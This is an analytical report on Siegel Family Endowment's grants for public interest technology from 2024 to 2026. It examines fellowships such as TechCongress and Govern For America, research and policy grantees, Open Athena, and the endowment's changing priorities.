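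There are still good reasons to use a fiscal sponsor. Without one, five foundations that want to make grants together would have to create a charity, appoint a board and hire accountants, which would use up much of the early money. Donors can also disclose what they give through a sponsor. Ford publishes the date, amount and purpose of each gift to the same charity, and Siegel named the projects in 2021. The simplest improvement would be for Siegel to name them again. But donors' lists show only the money given to the fund, so an outsider who wanted to judge the fund's choices would need a list of its own grants, with dates and amounts.

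### Government money

In 2024 Siegel and other foundations joined the US National Science Foundation in a programme called Responsible Design, Development and Deployment of Technologies. It awarded more than $18 million to 44 teams from several disciplines and sectors, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *2024 Year in Review* (2024). That averages about $410,000 a team, four times the average Network Challenge grant that year.

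By working with a federal agency, a small foundation can draw on the agency's reviewers, reach researchers who have never heard of public interest technology, and help shape a much larger programme with a modest gift. But the foundation also depends on the agency's priorities, which can change with an election.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced the largest sum, nearly $100 million in new commitments from government agencies and foundations, at an event on 16 July 2024 (New America, *Executive Branch Announces $100M in New Funding for Public Interest Technology*, 2024). The funders included the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, Ford, Siegel, the Kapor Foundation and the McGovern foundation, and David Siegel spoke at the event. Some of the money was for the Network Challenge and PIT-UN's New England hub.

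Knight lists a 2021 White House meeting on the subject among the field's milestones. That may have been a separate, earlier discussion, but the $100 million was announced in 2024. The figure combines promises from many bodies and may include the National Science Foundation programme, and the administration that announced it left office six months later. It is therefore better evidence of the field's standing in Washington that summer than of money that reached projects.

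### Tech Together and Humanity AI

Siegel both hosts and contributes to Tech Together, a yearly meeting for foundations and investors with a social aim. According to Siegel Family Endowment, the 2024 meeting lasted a day, drew more than 200 people and took place in the week when world leaders gather at the United Nations. The 2025 meeting lasted a day and a half, and Siegel Family Endowment's *Tech Together 2025* lists the GitLab Foundation, Heising-Simons, McGovern, Omidyar Network and the PIT Infrastructure Fund as co-hosts and sponsors alongside Siegel.

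Elder values Tech Together because funders there can admit what they don't know. He told Bridgespan that he belongs to four to six groups of AI funders, and that many of them rush to give money together before agreeing on its purpose. But he also says that coalitions must eventually lead to action. By that standard, a grant or joint investment that could be traced to a conversation at Tech Together would be better evidence of success than attendance.

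Elder gives Humanity AI as an example of a group with a clear purpose. Through it, Siegel funds work in labour, democracy, education, the arts and security with Omidyar Network and the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations.

The goal of giving people a say in AI rules out some grants, such as one that simply helps a charity buy chatbots, but it is still broad. It could cover both a union bargaining over software that monitors its members and a theatre company making a play about AI, and the foundations might struggle to judge which had given people more of a say.

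Siegel's influence on those choices may be limited. If the ten members split the $500 million equally over five years, each would give $10 million a year, nearly a quarter of what Siegel committed to all its causes in 2025. Foundations the size of Ford and MacArthur can afford that amount more easily, so they probably pay a larger share.

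## Grants to civic-technology and technology-policy groups

Siegel also makes grants directly to organisations in the field. Some place people in government or nonprofits, some do research and press for better policy, and a few build alternatives to commercial products. These three kinds of work roughly match the categories of people, governance and options in Knight and Maher's essay. The endowment usually announces its grants in rounds, giving one total and a list of recipients, so it is easier to see whom it supports than how much each group receives.

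### Technologists in Congress

TechCongress, a nonprofit, pays technologists to spend about a year advising members and committees of Congress. Its founder, Travis Moore, a former legislative director in the House, spent most of 2015 looking for money. A crowdfunding campaign raised only about $8,000, but it led to a Washington Post profile that helped bring in the Ford Foundation and a temporary home at New America, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023).

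Early-career fellows serve for ten months and mid-career fellows for twelve. TechCongress pays them, so an office can try out a technologist without paying a salary. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists an early-career stipend of $6,500 a month, plus help with health insurance and moving costs, and $500 for work clothes. Mid-career fellows need at least eight years of work or postgraduate study and receive $100,600 a year, according to America's Future (2026).

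Fellows attend an orientation on how Congress works before they start in an office. Eight of the 15 fellows in the 2026 class work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee, according to the placements in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Their subjects include data centres, export controls and online safety. Fellows do not always get the work they wanted. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection in 2019 but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, according to QOSHE's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

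TechCongress originally expected its fellows to return to industry after their year. Moore changed the plan after deciding that people in Congress become far more useful the longer they stay. He illustrates this with an output of one in the first year, then three, nine and 27, so one person who stays four years would do as much as 40 people who leave after one. The numbers are only illustrative, but a newcomer may plausibly need a year just to learn how a bill moves.

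TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the 130 fellows placed by December 2025, a little over a quarter, had become full-time congressional staff. The share was higher in the latest class, with five of 14 fellows staying on (TechCongress, 2025). TechCongress also reports in its recruitment material that over two-thirds of its fellows remain in the public sector, which would include jobs outside Congress.

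These figures are good for a small programme but well short of its own target. In 2023, when Congress had just under 30 technologists on staff, Moore estimated that it needed about 60 to have one present whenever it discussed a policy, and hoped to get there by 2026. If TechCongress adds five a year to its 35, and none of them leaves, it will reach 60 in about 2030. Offices may have hired other technologists on their own, which would also count as success.

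At current rates, stipends for a class like that of 2026 cost a modest sum, about $1.2 million. If five fellows stay on, that is roughly $245,000 for each one who stays, before recruiting and training costs. TechCongress takes no money from technology companies. It also lets no funder supply more than a fifth of its budget, so Siegel can take credit for only a small part of the result.

It is harder to tell whether laws have improved. Moore points out that the Senate Judiciary Committee held four hearings on technology in the two years before Facebook's chief executive testified in 2018, and had already held eleven in the Congress that began in 2023. But ChatGPT was released between those periods, so senators would probably have held more hearings even without the fellows.

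### Graduates in state agencies and student interns

Govern For America, which launched in 2018, places recent graduates in full-time government jobs for two years. The agencies pay their salaries from the first day. The organisation recruits the graduates and gives them training, coaching and a group of peers, because co-founder Octavia Abell had been lonely as a young state employee. In 2023 it had 48 fellows in 22 agencies, which were spending about $2.6 million a year on them (around $54,000 each), according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Empowering a New Generation to Address Big Challenges Through Public Service Leadership* (2023).

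This comes closer than TechCongress to solving the problem of who will employ technologists once foundations stop paying, because a public employer has already agreed to employ them. But many of the fellows are not strictly technologists. One fellow in Colorado's prison department, who knew from experience what it cost to stay in touch with someone in prison, set up a trial of free video calls for prisoners. That experience mattered more than the technology, which was ordinary. The trial led to a state law that funds prison phone calls.

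In Missouri, two fellows visited every county to ask about internet access, then used what they heard to challenge the federal maps that determined each state's share of broadband money. Missouri received $1.7 billion, which Siegel describes as far more than the original proposal. The endowment doesn't give the proposed figure, so its account doesn't show how much the fellows added, though even a tiny fraction of $1.7 billion would far exceed their salaries.

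Over four-fifths of Govern For America's fellows stay in the public sector, a higher share than TechCongress reports. But graduates who apply for a two-year government post probably already wanted a government career, while TechCongress often has to recruit people from better-paid work.

build4good, an initiative of New America, offers paid summer internships at nonprofits to students of computing and design. It began in spring 2020, when companies were withdrawing internships because of the pandemic and nonprofits were struggling to move their services online. An-Me Chung and two students matched the two groups, at first mostly through people they knew. Staff now vet the candidates, help each host to define a project that a student can finish in a summer, and arrange mentors, speakers and weekly calls. Small nonprofits like this because they rarely have time to sort through applications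 or anyone technical to supervise an intern.

Siegel Family Endowment's *Building the Next Generation of Public Tech Professionals* (2023) describes the work of several build4good interns. Paolo Esguerra, a computer science student at Queens College in New York, moved the login systems of the education nonprofit Digital Promise to a new service and kept working there while finishing a degree. Sarah Suchmann mapped after-school programmes across Oregon's 197 school districts, then took a job at a renewable energy firm. Interns said in a survey that they had become more open to nonprofit work. The case study doesn't report how many interns took part, what they were paid or how many later jobs followed, so build4good has the weakest evidence of the three, though it is also the youngest and requires the least of its participants.

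The federal cuts of 2025 do not seem to have shrunk TechCongress, which works in the legislature and relies on private money. It placed 14 fellows that year and 15 the next, although it had aimed for 20. Its alumni in federal agencies were more exposed to the cuts. Govern For America was also more vulnerable, because it depends on agency budgets and its broadband posts made the most sense while the federal government was giving states money for networks. It is unclear whether it lost placements. Siegel gave it another grant in December 2025.

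Princeton CITP's *Siegel PIT Summer Fellowship* placed one of its 2024 undergraduates at the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Students could lose placements like this if agencies don't have the staff to host them.

### Research and policy

By December 2024, Siegel Family Endowment had announced a round of over $16.3 million in grants, including grants to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society. CDT, which has campaigned since 1994 for civil rights and civil liberties online and works on both the law and the design of technology, received its grant for work on digital infrastructure. Data & Society, which studies technology's social effects, received its grant for research on policies for AI in the workplace, including workers' rights over their data.

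Knodel and colleagues' study came from CDT, and Washington and Cheung's essay came from Data & Society. Both are awkward reading for foundations like Siegel, and its support for the two groups suggests that it does not want only flattering research.

The #BlackTechFutures Research Institute, based at Stillman College, a historically Black college in Alabama, is building a network of researchers and practitioners who each focus on the Black technology community in their own city. The institute also makes policy recommendations and is assembling a public data archive. Siegel Family Endowment describes these aims in its case studies but says little there about what cities have done with the recommendations.

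The endowment also supports early-career researchers through its own fellowship. The 2024–2025 group had 14 fellows at 14 institutions, including CDT, Data & Society, #BlackTechFutures, Princeton and the Santa Fe Institute. They study subjects ranging from social media to workers' power, and the endowment brings them together so that, for instance, a labour economist can hear from someone who studies online communities. In its review of 2025, the endowment calls them "The People Who Changed Our Minds This Year" but gives no example of a decision that a fellow changed.

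The federal cuts hit this part of the portfolio hardest. John Irons, Siegel Family Endowment's head of research, reports that "nearly all" of its research grantees had lost money for existing projects or expected fewer opportunities in future. Because this combines actual losses with expected ones, it does not show how many projects stopped. The endowment responded by loosening the conditions on its grants and by funding the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends researchers' right to study technology's effects. It cannot replace the lost federal money because, as it points out, the cuts run to billions of dollars and private foundations give millions.

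### Alternatives to commercial products

New_ Public helps local communities across the United States run better online spaces, with the aim of helping people meet and take part in civic life. It also works with public broadcasters and similar organisations to develop prototypes for online conversation. Siegel Family Endowment highlights it as a grantee, together with the Media Economies Design Lab in Colorado, which looks for ways that users and workers could own and govern online businesses. The obvious test for New_ Public is whether people keep using its spaces when Facebook groups are free and their neighbours are already there, but Siegel's descriptions of the group do not yet include figures on this.

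Mozilla's Data Futures Lab worked on data stewardship, the rules for who may hold, share and use data. Delivery drivers, for example, might pool records of their pay and decide together which researchers could see them. The lab gave projects money and advice, and brought together people with similar ideas. It ran as a separate project from 2021 to 2024. According to Siegel, the lab's success led the wider Mozilla Foundation to adopt its approach so that more projects could last longer.

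That may be true. Good pilots are often absorbed into the organisation that ran them, and a foundation that calls itself risk capital should expect some of its projects to end after three years. But organisations also often describe closures this way when the money has run out. It would help to know how many of the lab's projects are still running, and whether Mozilla still spends as much on data stewardship as it did in 2023.

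Knight told Bridgespan that foundations helped pay for the open-source communities that built much of the internet's basic software, then gradually stepped away, although the people who maintain it still needed support. She wants funders to commit to such unglamorous work for the long term. Elder similarly prefers lasting infrastructure to isolated projects. Funders could act on this by giving groups like New_ Public longer grants that cover maintenance as well as new prototypes.

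### Who received money in early 2026

The payment list for the first half of 2026 shows each payee and amount, with a total of $35,114,483. It does not give the purpose of any payment, so the grouping below is a judgement based on what each organisation does.

| Recipients | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| BetaNYC, New America, University of Washington Tech Policy Lab, Federation of American Scientists, Aspen Institute | $1.35 million | 3.8% |
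| The same five, plus the Center for American Progress and GovLab | $2.52 million | 7.2% |
| Open Athena | $10 million | 28.5% |

The five organisations in the top row are the clearest examples of civic-technology and technology-policy groups. BetaNYC is a civic-technology group in New York. In *Government Capacity*, the Federation of American Scientists invites people who have worked in federal, state and city digital teams to help redesign how government builds its services. The Aspen Institute runs Aspen Digital, which Siegel has funded to examine how new technologies affect public information.

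The other two are more doubtful cases. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, has received Siegel money for work on AI and jobs, which could equally belong under the endowment's focus on work. GovLab, at New York University, hosts a new Questions Lab that aims to make asking questions a rigorous discipline. If GovLab's $165,000 is for that lab, the grant has more to do with Siegel's grantmaking method than with public interest technology.

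The low shares need some caution because a list for the whole of 2026 could show a considerably higher share. When Siegel Family Endowment published this list, about $14.2 million of the total, or 40 percent, had not yet been paid but was scheduled for payment by 31 August. The list does not include TechCongress, Govern For America, CDT, Data & Society or New_ Public, but this may only be because Siegel has tended to announce grants to these groups near the end of the year.

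### Open Athena

Open Athena received two payments of $5 million, more than any other organisation on the list. By the end of 2025 it had helped researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere turn prototypes into reusable models for genomics, climate and materials science.

If the amounts on the payment list are the ones announced, Open Athena received roughly 70 percent of the $14 million round that Siegel Family Endowment (2026) announced on 14 May, although most of the announcement is about schools and computing education. Fifteen of the other recipients also appear on the list, and their payments total about $3.2 million.

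Open Athena can reasonably be considered public interest technology. Its models are open and give scientists an alternative to what companies sell, and Elder counts technologists who build alternatives as part of the field. But it directly serves researchers at wealthy universities, and the public benefits later, if a model leads to a useful discovery. It also does not obviously give communities a say in the design, which Siegel asks for elsewhere. Including Open Athena raises the field's share of the list from 4–7 percent to 32–36 percent, so any share quoted for public interest technology at Siegel should come with a note on whether Open Athena is included.

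In announcing these grants, the endowment did not say whether David Siegel has any role at Open Athena. He may well have none, but for a grant of this size, a sentence clarifying this would be useful.

### The rounds from 2024 to 2026

| Announced | Total | Recipients include |
|---|---|---|
| By November 2024 | over $10.4 million | Aurora Institute, Center on Rural Innovation |
| By December 2024 | over $16.3 million | TechCongress, Govern For America, CDT, Data & Society, New_ Public |
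| 29 July 2025 | nearly $17 million | Aspen Digital, Stanford's d.school |
| 4 December 2025 | $15.6 million | Govern For America, New_ Public, PIT-UN |
| 14 May 2026 | $14 million | Open Athena, GovLab |
| 30 November 2026 | $27.9 million | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Aspen Digital |

Siegel Family Endowment gave the $10.4 million to 28 organisations, mainly for schools and workforce training. The July 2025 round also went mostly to education and work, with some money for local innovation (Siegel Family Endowment, 2025). The December 2025 round supported public interest technology more directly. Its total is $15.4 million in the headline of the release but $15.6 million in the text (Siegel Family Endowment, 2025).

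The announced rounds are a poor measure of the endowment's yearly spending. The two in 2025 total about $32.6 million, but the endowment reported commitments of $44 million for that year, so it evidently makes some grants without announcing them in rounds.

On 30 November, Siegel Family Endowment (2026) announced $27.9 million for recipients including the Advanced Education Research and Development Fund, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the ASU Foundation, Aspen Digital, Bellwether and the Biodesign Challenge. Four of these six, counting Aspen Digital as part of the Aspen Institute, were already on the mid-year list with payments due by the end of August. The November round probably includes some of the same money, so adding it to the $35.1 million would overstate what Siegel gave in 2026.

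### A new label or a new priority

In 2024 Siegel Family Endowment divided its infrastructure work into three "inquiry areas", the research questions around which it groups grants. They were public interest technology, technology policy, and "Beyond Connectivity", which dealt with what people can do online once they have a connection. By 2026 the work had two areas, civic knowledge infrastructure and the development and governance of emerging technology, and public interest technology no longer had its own.

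Part of this change is relabelling, since the governance area covers much of what technology policy did, and CDT fits in either. Knight and Elder still discussed public interest technology as a field in August 2026, and Siegel Family Endowment still writes of strengthening the field's "ecosystem" when describing its work with other funders. PIT-UN and the PIT Infrastructure Fund both received money in December 2025.

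But the new areas also differ in substance. Civic knowledge means the shared information, local understanding and trusted relationships that people need to take part in public life. It includes libraries, newsrooms and archives, which were not central to the old area. The earlier aim of improving how government delivers services is no longer prominent. The featured grantees in 2024 were Govern For America, the Public Interest Tech Fund and All Tech Is Human, a group that connects people who work on technology and society. In 2026 they were New_ Public, CDT and the Media Economies Design Lab.

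The endowment's interest seems to have moved from developing a profession towards changing how communities build and govern technology. This change of priority is real, though probably gradual, and may be a sensible response to AI. It is also a risk for fellowships, because few other funders will pay for a programme whose benefits appear only after its graduates have spent several years in government. The next grants to TechCongress and Govern For America will be better evidence of the endowment's priorities than the wording of its website.
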